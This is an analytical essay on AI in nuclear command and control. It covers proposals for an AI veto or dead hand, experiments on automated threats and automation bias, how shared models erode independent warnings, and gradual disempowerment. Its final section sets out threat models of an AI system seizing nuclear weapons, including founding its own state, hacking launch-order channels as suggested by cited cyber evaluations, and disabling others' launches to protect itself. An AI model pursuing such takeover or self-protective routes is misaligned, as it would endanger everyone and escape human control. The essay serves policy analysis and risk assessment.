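However, this calculation assumes that the AI's errors are independent of the officers'. If both rely on the same faulty radar data, the AI may agree much more often than 1 time in 10 when the officers are wrong. If it agreed every time, the chance of a mistaken launch would return to 1 in 100, and the AI's key would have added only failures. The AI would therefore need a different kind of evidence from the officers, for the same reason that American warning officers want both infrared and radar. Officers might also become less careful if they expected the AI to catch their mistakes, and if they ordered ten times as many mistaken launches, the benefit would disappear.

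The key would also give an enemy something new to attack. A hacker who made the AI block every order would disarm the country. Letting people override the block would solve this, but a president who believed a false alarm would presumably override it too. A compromise would be to let the AI impose a delay and a second conference. The delay would do serious harm only if the state could not retaliate after absorbing an attack. In the United States, a veto would also raise a constitutional problem, because it would give software a power over the president's order that neither Congress nor any general has.

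### The case for a dead hand

The main reason to let AI launch nuclear weapons is fear of decapitation, an attack that kills the leaders or cuts them off before they can order retaliation. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who taught nuclear strategy to American officers, made the best-known case for doing so in *America Needs a Dead Hand* (2019).

Lowther and McGiffin begin with what they call attack-time compression. Soviet bombers in the 1950s needed hours to reach the United States, whereas ballistic missiles need half an hour or less. They quote a RAND engineer who thought a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch. They also worry about stealthy cruise missiles on routes that are hard to track. The president might then have no time to decide on a response and send the order.

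Lowther and McGiffin consider three remedies before turning to AI. The United States could build forces that survive a surprise attack, such as missiles on trucks and trains. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming. Or it could put missiles close to its rivals, so that they had equally little time to react and might agree to negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin find drawbacks in each, so they add a fourth option, in which the president would decide in advance how to respond to various attacks. An AI system would then detect an attack, choose the response approved for it and direct the forces. They call this a dead hand, although it would not wait for the leaders to die before acting.

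They include substantial caveats, writing that AI "is no panacea" and that its failures are numerous. They point out that nobody can learn nuclear war by playing it over and over, as a program can learn the board game Go. They insist only that the United States deal with the shrinking decision time, not that it choose the AI option. Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, later admitted that their title had been deliberately provocative and that most of the reaction was critical.

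Five years after the original article, War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* described the design in more detail. In peacetime, a new president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warnings faster and remind the president of the earlier choice. In a crisis, the president could switch it to automatic and tell the enemy so. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree at each step, and a person would intervene if they didn't.

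That last safeguard has the same weakness as the blocking key, because algorithms of different designs can make the same mistake if they learn from the same data. The reason for building the system is also doubtful, since American submarines could retaliate even after the enemy's warheads had landed. Lowther and McGiffin object that relying on such forces means accepting many American deaths in the first strike. But automatic retaliation would not stop missiles already in flight either, and at best would destroy weapons that the enemy had held back.

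McGuire similarly argues on ChinaTalk that automation would add substantial risk for minimal benefit, because the United States has planned extensively for decapitation and trusts its officers to carry out a valid order. The case for automation would be stronger if submarines became easy to find. McGuire doubts that the United States can count on hiding them even for the next five to ten years, as AI gets better at picking faint signals out of noise. Vaddi doesn't think such detection is close.

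### Machines and believable threats

A state might also automate its weapons to make its threats more believable. If one nuclear power threatens another that can retaliate, carrying out the threat would be close to suicide, so the other side may think it is a bluff. *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, describes how a state could try to get around this by leaving itself no choice but to carry out the threat. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, and an enemy who knows this has to expect a fight. Strategists often compare this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and one throws the steering wheel out of the window.

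One of Schelling's examples was a threat to launch missiles automatically. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American statesman Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin, "our rockets will fly automatically". His colleagues around the table repeated "automatically" in chorus. Schelling treated this as a performance, and suspected that Khrushchev might not yet have had missiles that could reach Washington. He thought a government would find it very hard to convince an enemy that it would not reconsider at the last moment and offer what his children called "one more chance". In a magazine article, he also called for American forces that would not "go off like a match in a fireworks factory" at the first alarm.

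In 1960, Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, described an extreme form of automatic retaliation. In a passage that Air Force Magazine reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (Kahn, 2014), he imagined a $10 billion device that could kill everyone on Earth. A computer connected to sensors across the United States would set it off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country. Kahn then imagined a version that also punished lesser offences. The United States would publish a list of things the Soviet Union must not do, and the computer would set off the device if it detected a violation. The Soviets would rush to build a machine with their own list, and Kahn expected the first rule on each list to forbid the other side's machine.

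Kahn described these devices in order to reject them. A Hudson Institute paper lists the six qualities he wanted in a deterrent: it should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. The doomsday machine is extremely frightening, and no appeal could stop it from retaliating, but he judged it "not sufficiently controllable". If deterrence failed, or the programmers had made a mistake, nobody could limit the damage. He was surprised that everyone he spoke to rejected the idea. His main explanation, apart from moral and political revulsion, was that the United States and the Soviet Union were both fairly satisfied with their position and had a lot to lose. That explanation would not apply to a government that expects to lose everything anyway.

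Threats may also be frightening without a machine. The political scientists Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott argue that human psychology already adds an element of chance to a crisis, because no leader can be sure what an opponent is thinking or feeling.

### A test on British MPs

Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested the theory on British citizens and Members of Parliament. They published the results in January in *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) and discussed them in an August essay, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026).

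The scenario takes place in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russian forces have invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the United Kingdom and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, people control the launch, while in the other, Russian AI systems will launch automatically if early-warning systems detect that NATO has launched a missile or deployed strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed Putin's order, and in the automated version they have also confirmed that the system is switched on.

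Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment three times. In the first survey, each person read either the ordinary threat or the automated one, which stated that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. This wording might have exaggerated the effect, so they dropped it from the later surveys. Because the sample of MPs was small, each MP read both versions, in random order. The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the ordinary one.

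| Survey | Respondents | Belief that Russia would launch if NATO intervened | Support for intervening anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 800 citizens | 12.3 points higher | Lower |
| February 2024 | About 1,060 citizens | Higher | Slightly lower, possibly by chance |
| October 2024 | 117 MPs | No difference, about 39 per cent for both | About 9 points lower |

The August essay puts the effect on citizens' beliefs at over 13 points, a figure that seems to come from the second survey. In the first survey, 20 per cent of citizens strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent for the ordinary one. But 42 to 47 per cent still supported using missiles or aircraft, depending on the version. Citizens also thought automation made an accidental Russian launch more likely, by about 13 points in the first survey, while the MPs' answers did not differ significantly.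 Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the automated threat did not make citizens more hostile to Russia or more eager to spend on defence.

The hardest result to explain is that MPs were less willing to intervene against the automated threat, yet did not find it more believable. If automation works by convincing the target that a launch is more likely, they should have found the threat more believable too. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. MPs may have been less sure how likely a launch was when a machine was involved, since nobody can bargain with it, and so have preferred to avoid the worst case. Or they may have thought that voters would more readily forgive a retreat from an unprecedented kind of threat. The surveys don't show which explanation is right, and with only 117 MPs, the 9-point effect itself is uncertain.

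These results offer only limited encouragement to a leader hoping to use automation for blackmail. Schwartz and Horowitz call the changes "meaningful but modest", and most respondents did not change their views. Some people also read a vaguer nuclear threat, which was less credible and less effective than either explicit one, so a leader could get part of the benefit by making a clear threat without automating anything. Most importantly, the scenario skips the hardest step, getting the other side to believe in the machine, by having the respondents' own intelligence agencies vouch for it.

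### Why leaders might refuse

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that governments are unlikely ever to hand launch decisions to machines, mainly because leaders who would not let AI choose a Supreme Court judge will not let it make the most important decision of their lives. Authoritarian rulers guard their power even more closely. In China, operational authority over nuclear weapons belongs to the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party. Researchers who examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions.

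The technology is another obstacle. An AI system in charge of nuclear weapons would have to withstand every enemy attempt to feed it false data, and it would have no past nuclear wars to learn from. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) adds that a system trained on other crises would be more likely to miss or misread signals in a nuclear one. In the CSIS debate, Scharre said that AI might give the right answer 80 or 90 per cent of the time, which is good enough for many jobs but not for controlling nuclear weapons. He was most worried about a system that worked well in peacetime, won officers' trust and then failed in a war.

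AI has become much more capable since that debate in January 2025, so its success rate on familiar tasks is a weaker objection than it was. The lack of a realistic test is still an objection, but human leaders have no experience of nuclear war either, so it counts against machines only if people handle unfamiliar situations better. Petrov did in 1983, when he asked himself why an American attack would begin with only five missiles. One case doesn't prove that people generally do better, but a government would be taking a huge risk if it assumed that software would also flag such a small attack as suspicious.

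AI Frontiers also expects a public outcry. Only 3 per cent of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time", and a law for the 2025 budget year calls for a human in the loop in nuclear decisions. Armed forces also have little need for AI in nuclear strikes. They use it in conventional war to find and strike thousands of moving targets, but most nuclear targets are large and chosen long in advance.

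These arguments are strong against letting AI decide outright, particularly in a democracy with submarines, but much weaker against a dead hand. A leader who sets up a system that acts only after his death gives up no power while he is alive. The Soviet leadership guarded its authority as closely as any, and still built Perimeter. Public opinion also matters less where voters can't remove the government and it can build such a system in secret.

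### Weak states, losing states and bluffs

The governments with the most reason to automate are those that fear a stronger enemy could kill their leaders at the start of a war. Ford thinks autonomous launch is unlikely in general but wouldn't "put anything past the North Koreans". A 2022 North Korean law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. Officers with standing orders could carry out that strike, so the law doesn't necessarily require a machine to launch it.

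For a dictator, however, standing orders are risky because they give generals the power to use nuclear weapons, and the generals might hesitate, fire too early or turn on him. McGuire believes the Russians have an automated system because they distrust their own people. So the jealousy about power that AI Frontiers describes could lead a ruler to prefer software, which cannot stage a coup, to officers.

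Schwartz and Horowitz add that states losing a conventional war might also automate nuclear launch. A leader who expects to lose his office or his life if defeated may accept a risk that a more secure leader would refuse. They also expect AI to speed up conventional fighting, which could make governments fear a sudden collapse and automate launch in preparation. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) describes a similar pressure on states that fear falling behind in technology or losing a credible second strike.

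But weak states tend to have the poorest warning systems, so a dead hand would have less evidence to work with and be more likely to fire by mistake. The states most tempted to build one, which can't afford good sensors or enough missiles for some to survive a first strike, are therefore also the least able to make it safe. They would usually do better to hide their missiles or keep them moving, which protects their ability to retaliate without giving up control over launch.

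A state that wants to frighten others also has to convince them that the machine exists, and they know it could be bluffing. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that the bluff can work without being fully believed. Suppose the target thinks a machine would carry out the threat 90 per cent of the time and a human leader only 10 per cent. If the target sees one chance in four that the machine is real, it estimates the chance of a launch at 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1, or 30 per cent, three times the risk from the leader alone. If it has caught the state bluffing before and sees only one chance in twenty, its estimate falls to 14 per cent. These numbers are invented too, but they illustrate why a false claim could be useful and why it would become less useful with repetition.

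A government would find it very hard to prove that it had given an AI control of its nuclear weapons and could not take it back. No state would show an enemy the source code, because the enemy might find a way to disable the system. A public test could show that software can fire a missile, but not that it controls the nuclear ones or that nobody can stop it. Any sensible enemy would suspect a hidden off switch, because any sensible leader would want one. With the switch, the threat again depends on what a person would do at the last moment, which is the problem the AI was supposed to solve.

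This difficulty mainly affects governments that want to use automation for blackmail. A dead hand can also reassure the leaders who own it, as Yarynich said of Perimeter, and it can do that without any outsider believing in it. The Soviet Union never announced Perimeter during the Cold War. Another government that feared decapitation could also build an automated system in secret, and other states might not find out until a crisis.

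## Could control pass to AI while humans still give the orders?

A state could follow every rule about human launch authority while machines, in practice, determine the decision. This de facto delegation could develop without anyone choosing or noticing it, even under leaders who oppose giving AI the authority to launch.

### From sensor to signature

Suppose an American satellite picks up heat over Siberia during a crisis some years from now. Software selects which signals to show an officer and discards the rest as reflections, fires or faulty readings. A second program combines the remaining signals with radar tracks, intercepted messages and reports of troop movements, and summarises them as a probable attack by 40 missiles, with 93 per cent confidence. A third program drafts possible responses, estimates the deaths each would cause and ranks them. The president joins the conference,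 hears the summary and sees three options, one marked as best. With about six minutes to decide, the president approves that one.

People could have intervened at every stage. But the president never saw the signals the software discarded or the options it left out, and asking about them would have used up the time left to decide. The president was free to refuse, but any evidence for refusing would have come through the same software.

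Presidents already depend on other people in much the same way. Officers wrote the war plans in the football, and analysts choose what reaches the conference. If relying on a staff doesn't mean losing control, relying on software needn't either. But members of a staff have different training and sources, may disagree in front of the president, and can explain how they know something. Copies of one AI model tend to make the same mistake at once, and a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. The danger therefore depends more on whether everything the president hears has passed through the same AI than on how much AI a system contains.

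An exercise could test for de facto delegation. Organisers would change the software's output, keep the underlying facts the same, and see whether the leader's decision changed too. If it nearly always did, and nobody caught the errors, the software would effectively be making the decision.

Some stages of this scenario are much more developed than others. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports that the United States already uses older, rule-based AI to merge early-warning data from several command centres. At an earlier workshop in Washington, which the paper describes, 30 specialists saw little risk in that use or in maintenance software, but considered planning, targeting and decision support more dangerous. They were particularly concerned about software that predicts how an adversary will behave.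 Supporters hope that AI will give leaders more time, but some participants feared that fast analysis would encourage fast decisions and leave leaders less time.

Reliance on AI may well begin outside nuclear command. Shanahan warns that intelligence tools, conventional weapons and planning software affect what leaders believe in a nuclear crisis, and that leaders may not know AI was involved. For example, an analyst might use a chatbot to summarise reports on Russian exercises. The summary could go into a broader assessment, and a nuclear planner might rely on that assessment months later without knowing that part of it came from a chatbot.

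*Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that the Pentagon gives AI for planning and intelligence analysis a higher priority than nuclear uses. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because AI could indirectly affect a president's view through planning and analysis. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the Washington think tank IAPS, warns that such tools could lead to mistaken targets or unintended escalation "even where a human remains formally in control".

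### Do officers trust machines too much?

De facto delegation would be less worrying if the people receiving the advice judged it well. Psychologists call it automation bias when people rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. The opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves trust, is called algorithm aversion.

Both mistakes have contributed to deaths in war. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 in which American Patriot air-defence batteries misidentified friendly aircraft, killing three people. The automated identification failed, and the crews' usual practice was to leave the system on its automatic settings. (This is Lauren Kahn, not Herman Kahn of the doomsday machine.) The opposite happened in 1988, when the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According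 to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

In their first experiment, published in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten real ones, with either seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The survey described the algorithm or analyst as either thoroughly tested or still in training. The recommendation was randomly right or wrong.

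The estimated chance that people would change their answer to match the AI's was 20 per cent among those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25 per cent among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The AI's advice was often right, so these figures measure how much people relied on it, not how often it misled them.

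The newer study by Kahn and colleagues measured mistakes directly and tested future officers. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did the same task, and the researchers compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the comparison group. These are percentages of all trials in those rounds, including those in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice alone, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the comparison group, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

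The cadets also paid more attention to whether the adviser had been tested. They switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was still in training. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made almost no difference to them. Neither distinction mattered much to the matched members of the public.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which they interpret as widespread algorithm aversion. The figure is probably too high. The 236 cadets had five easy rounds each, and an AI gave the advice in four rounds out of nine, so there should have been about 524 easy rounds with AI advice. The analysis contains 516 trials, so it seems to include nearly all of these rounds, even those in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right and had no reason to switch.

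The lower rate of automation bias is encouraging but is based on only 20 mistakes by cadets. The researchers think military education and AI training may explain it, but they cannot show this. The public took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. They also got only 52 per cent right in practice, hardly better than guessing, while the cadets got 77 per cent. Adjusting for practice scores only partly accounts for this difference.

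Nuclear warning would also be a harder test. The researchers excluded the difficult rounds, in which one feature of the aircraft was completely hidden, from this analysis because respondents couldn't verify the answer. A president looking at a summary of satellite data couldn't verify the software's answer either, and wouldn't have a cadet's training. A warning officer might have seen the software give correct answers every day for years. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found more automation bias with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied. Shanahan complained in 2025 that language models were too brittle for nuclear intelligence work. That may matter less as the models improve, but people will then be less likely to check them.

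### When two alarms are really one

Independent evidence is the traditional protection against a false warning, and an example with invented numbers shows how much it helps. Suppose an attack is under way in one in a million alert periods. A sensor detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm in one in 10,000 periods without an attack.

In a billion periods there would be 1,000 attacks. The sensor would detect 990 of them and give about 100,000 false alarms. If an alarm sounds, the chance of a real attack is therefore 990 out of 100,990, or about 1 per cent. The sensor is very accurate, but attacks are so rare that nearly all its alarms are false.

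If a second sensor were added that is just as accurate but works on a different principle, about 980 of the 1,000 attacks would set off both. Only one in 10,000 of the first sensor's false alarms would coincide with a false alarm from the second, which leaves about ten cases where both sound falsely. If both sensors sound, the chance of an attack is therefore 980 out of 990, or about 99 per cent.

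This calculation fails if one AI model processes both feeds and misreads them for the same reason. It might have learned from its training data that a certain pattern means a launch, and so interpret ambiguous radar tracks to fit an ambiguous flash of heat. If every false alarm on one feed produces a false alarm on the other, two alarms are no stronger evidence of an attack than one. The table shows this case and some intermediate ones, assuming that the feeds still miss real attacks independently.

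| Two alarms sound, and ... | Real attacks per billion periods | False double alarms per billion periods | Chance of a real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| the errors are independent | 980 | 10 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 false alarms affects both feeds | 980 | about 1,010 | 49% |
| 1 in 10 false alarms affects both feeds | 980 | about 10,000 | 9% |
| every false alarm affects both feeds | 980 | about 100,000 | 1% |

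Even a small overlap between the feeds' false alarms causes most of the loss in reliability. If only one in 100 false alarms affects both feeds, a double alarm goes from almost certainly real to about as likely to be false as real. An officer who saw two matching alarms could not tell which row of the table applied, and might never have seen a double alarm before.

Shanahan describes a broader version of this problem, in which an error from a flawed or sabotaged model spreads through connected systems. One program's mistaken intelligence summary could lead a second program to rate a radar track as hostile, and a third could then treat that rating as confirmation of the summary.

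AI could also reduce false alarms, as Agahi argues, but fewer errors don't fully make up for lost independence. Suppose the shared model gives a tenth as many false alarms as the old sensors, but every one appears in both feeds. The chance that a single alarm meant a real attack would rise from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent. But false double alarms would rise from ten to about 10,000 per billion periods, because the two old sensors worked separately. The improvement helps only if officers know that the second alarm adds no information. Adding AI is safer if each feed has its own model, trained on different data, or if the software can only flag doubts about an alarm that people and older equipment have already checked.

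### Predicting an attack before any launch

AI may influence leaders even more before any missile takes off, when they have more time but weaker evidence. American planners call operations that stop a missile on the ground "left of launch." The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* traces the first public use of the phrase to a 2014 memo between the heads of the Army and Navy, and says the idea now covers cyberattacks, sabotage and air strikes on launch sites. Such operations require knowing where the missiles are and when the enemy intends to fire them, and companies are offering AI to help with both.

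One of them, Rhombus Power, has a $200 million contract with the US Air Force for an AI platform for strategic decisions. Its advisers include the retired general Stanley McChrystal, who wrote that the company had predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine better than the American national security agencies. The New Republic reports that one of its products made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were accurate, and suggests that 78 per cent accuracy may be too low to rely on when deciding whether to start a nuclear conflict.

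A higher accuracy rate wouldn't necessarily help. A program that had predicted "no nuclear attack today" every day since 1946 would have been right every time, but useless. Leaders would need to know how often the software predicts an attack that isn't coming, and they can't learn much about that from its record on other events.

A wrong prediction could also make a later false alarm much more convincing. In the example above, an alarm meant only a 1 per cent chance of attack because attacks were so rare. Suppose prediction software wrongly raises its estimate of the chance of an attack from one in a million to one in a thousand, and leaders believe it. The same alarm would now imply a 91 per cent chance. Petrov doubted the 1983 alarm because he thought the reported attack implausible to begin with. If software supplies both the alarm and the background estimate, a single mistake could produce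 a false alarm and also make it believable.

Pre-emption would also hide a false prediction. If a state destroys an enemy's missiles because software predicted a launch, nobody may ever learn whether the enemy was going to fire, and people may even consider the strike a success.

Predictions can calm a crisis too. Rhombus officials say their software once helped reduce tension between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases, which could have looked like nuclear preparations, was something else. The claim comes from the company that sells the software, but it is plausible because an accurate tool would often find no threat.

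Software that finds an enemy's mobile launchers also puts leaders under time pressure. The launchers can move within minutes, so by locating them the software would in effect set a deadline for destroying them. The other side's leaders would also feel they had less time if they believed AI could find their forces. Shanahan thinks this could encourage both sides to strike first. The less time leaders have, the more they must rely on the summary they are given.

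### Slowing down and saying no

The six-minute limit in the scenario applies only to a president who wants to be able to launch on warning, so leaders don't have to accept it. The workshop participants pointed out that a government could give its leaders more time in other ways, such as by changing its doctrine, and that some of these might be less risky than using AI.

Leaders also sometimes reject the option their advisers prefer. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Joint Chiefs of Staff urged President Kennedy to bomb the Soviet missiles, but he chose a naval blockade and negotiated through back channels. Kennedy had days to think and advisers who disagreed with each other. If a single AI system had ranked his options and put the blockade third, he could still have chosen it, but he would have heard less of the case for it.

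People's attitudes to blame may also favour restraint. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action, even when the results are the same. A leader who shares this attitude would hesitate to launch on the basis of a machine's output. Standing procedures could weaken this hesitation. Kahn and colleagues warn that an armed force could order its personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, which would cause harm even if no individual was biased.

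Refusal therefore offers real protection, but mainly to a government that can survive a first strike, has time to decide, and gets advice from separate sources.

### When institutions stop needing people

These replies assume that people who can judge the evidence will still be there in a crisis. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could slowly remove such people from most of society's institutions without a sudden takeover. Citizens have influence over a state because they vote and because it needs them as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs people in his security forces, and they can refuse an order or stand aside while someone overthrows him. If AI does the work of citizens, the state has less reason to serve them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their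 citizens.

Control could pass to AI without any AI system rebelling. States would adopt AI to keep up with their rivals and save money. Rulers would also like officials who don't take bribes or build a power base of their own. In the milder version of this future, elections continue and politicians still sign the laws, but they ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean.

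Nuclear command could change in the same way. Many people now stand between a sensor and a launch. In the American system hardly any of them has a formal veto, but each can ask a question, notice something odd or hesitate. Replacing one of them with software removes one of these informal checks, and no single replacement looks like a transfer of launch authority. After a generation, the president might still carry the biscuit while nobody at the conference could assess an attack without the software. Participants in the 2025 workshop worried about this loss of skill, and about panic if the AI then failed.

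Conventional warfare already shows how quickly AI can reduce the need for people. Kahn and colleagues report that an American Army corps, using 20 people and an AI tool for finding targets called the Maven Smart System, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. With a smaller staff, fewer people can notice a bad strike, although most of the 2,000 would never have stopped one.

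Commanders feel pressure to compete in adopting AI. Admiral Richard Correll, who leads STRATCOM, said that the first nation to make full and responsible use of AI for sensing, planning and command would gain a "profound, possibly existential advantage", according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. He wants AI to preserve human judgement, but he also called for tools that "a commander refuses to deploy without". A force that always deploys with such tools may soon lose the ability to operate without them.

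The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues' theory includes only the feedback that speeds the process up, and leaves out people who notice what is happening, organise and fight back. He draws on the historian Alex Roland, who compared a new technology to an open door that people may decide not to walk through. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They think people may see the danger and still fail to stop it, because those who hold back will lose out to those who don't.

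Jedlička has the stronger argument on nuclear command, because it is one of the areas where states lose least by holding back on AI. A company that makes decisions more slowly than its competitors may go bankrupt, but a state that can reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack still deters its enemies even if their computers are faster. Workshop participants with government experience also said that hardly anyone wants to take risks with nuclear command, and that much of the American equipment is too old to run modern AI.

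The theory is more convincing for intelligence and conventional operations, where speed wins battles and AI is spreading fastest. Leaders rely on the same intelligence in a nuclear crisis. People are also less likely to resist AI's spread into intelligence work, because it is harder to see. A proposal to give software a launch key would cause an outcry in most democracies, but few people would notice if three apparently separate intelligence reports had all come from the same model.

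## Could an AI system seize nuclear weapons?

Delegation and gradual reliance both require a government's cooperation, even if unwitting. In a seizure, an AI system, or people using one, would take control of nuclear weapons against a government's will. There is no public evidence that any AI system has tried this.

"Seizing" nuclear weapons can mean possessing them, being able to fire them, being able to stop others from firing theirs, or causing a human government to fire. Some of these are possible without the others. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had well over a thousand strategic warheads on its soil but could not launch them, because Moscow controlled the codes. A false warning could also lead a government to fire without anyone else controlling its weapons. In 1983, sunlight on clouds set off a Soviet attack warning.

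### Holding the weapons

To steal a warhead, an AI system would need people willing, or robots able, to get past the guards, take the warhead out of a vault or off a missile, move it and hide it. An army would be hunting for them within hours. The stolen warhead might also be useless, since many have coded locks.

Building a nuclear weapon would require fissile material, and the plants that make it are large and hard to hide. This is partly why Carl Shulman, who researches the long-term effects of AI, doesn't begin his account of an AI takeover with nuclear weapons. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that biological weapons depend much less on heavy infrastructure such as centrifuges and uranium mines.

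An AI system could get nuclear weapons more easily if it already controlled the territory or the army that had them. The philosopher Simon Goldstein describes in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* how AI systems might become that powerful without starting out as a state. They could organise strikes, pool money in cryptocurrencies, set up forces to protect one another and eventually collect taxes. Goldstein also thinks AI systems could win a civil war in a weak state and found their own state there. If the weak state had nuclear weapons, the AI systems might gain control of them too. The nearest precedent is the Soviet collapse, after which Russia recovered the warheads in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan by agreement.

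### Being able to fire them

To fire nuclear weapons, an AI system would have to get launch crews to accept a false order or find a technical way to bypass them. In the United States, authentication checks and two-person rules guard against false orders. In Russia, fewer people might notice a false order if the General Staff bypassed the missile crews. In China, most warheads are not mounted on missiles.

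Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, doubt that hackers could attack the weapons directly. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks.) They point out that the weapons are not networked, that the first atomic bombs contained no computers, and that missiles can work with 1950s technology. They find it more conceivable that advanced AI could interfere with the systems that transmit launch orders, but treat this only as a possibility.

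### How good are AI systems at hacking?

The best current models are very good at breaking into ordinary computers. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. The review combines about fifteen tests, mostly of exploiting software weaknesses rather than finding them, into one index. On this index, the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 per cent confidence interval 3 to 13 months).

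The model's advantage in finding weaknesses is less clear. In May 2026, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded for 21 notable organisations was 262 per cent above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. Mythos Preview found one minor weakness in curl, which is among the most heavily checked software in the world. Mythos 5 followed in June, and Epoch AI considers it modestly better. Anthropic has released newer versions since.

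The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether the model could carry out a complete attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model captured the network in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had ever done so. It failed in a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control equipment. By May, a newer version had captured the company network in six of ten attempts and completed Cooling Tower in three, according to Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

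Progress has also been accelerating. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, task length would grow about 34-fold in two years. Models released since February have exceeded the trend.

However, these results don't show that a model could get into an isolated nuclear system. AISI gave the model access to the simulated networks, which nobody was defending, and didn't penalise it for actions that would have triggered alarms. Many of the tests in Epoch AI's index use common software, such as a browser engine and the Linux operating system, which models can learn about from huge amounts of public text and code. Nuclear command equipment is secret, specialised and often old, so a model would have had little chance to study it or practise on it. Even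 a model that got in might not be able to launch anything, because many systems then require a person to turn a key.

Attackers have breached isolated systems before. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant that had no internet connection. But most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, whose intelligence services had probably worked on it for years. With AI, such an attack could eventually take much less work. Nuclear states are also replacing old command equipment with systems that contain more software, so they have good reason to keep the physical separation and the human steps.

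### Stopping others from firing

An AI system that mainly wanted to protect itself might care less about firing nuclear weapons than about preventing a launch against it. Blocking a launch is in one respect easier than carrying one out, because it requires disrupting only one of the steps the launch depends on. But nuclear states have built many separate ways to launch so that no single failure will disarm them.

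Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has claimed that superintelligent systems could find an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib are unsure about this claim. The United States divides its nuclear weapons among land-based missiles, bombers and submarines, and physics limits how much usable noise from a submarine can travel through churning seawater. Shulman takes the possibility more seriously, and suggests that AI could find submarines and truck-mounted missiles by interpreting sensor data better.

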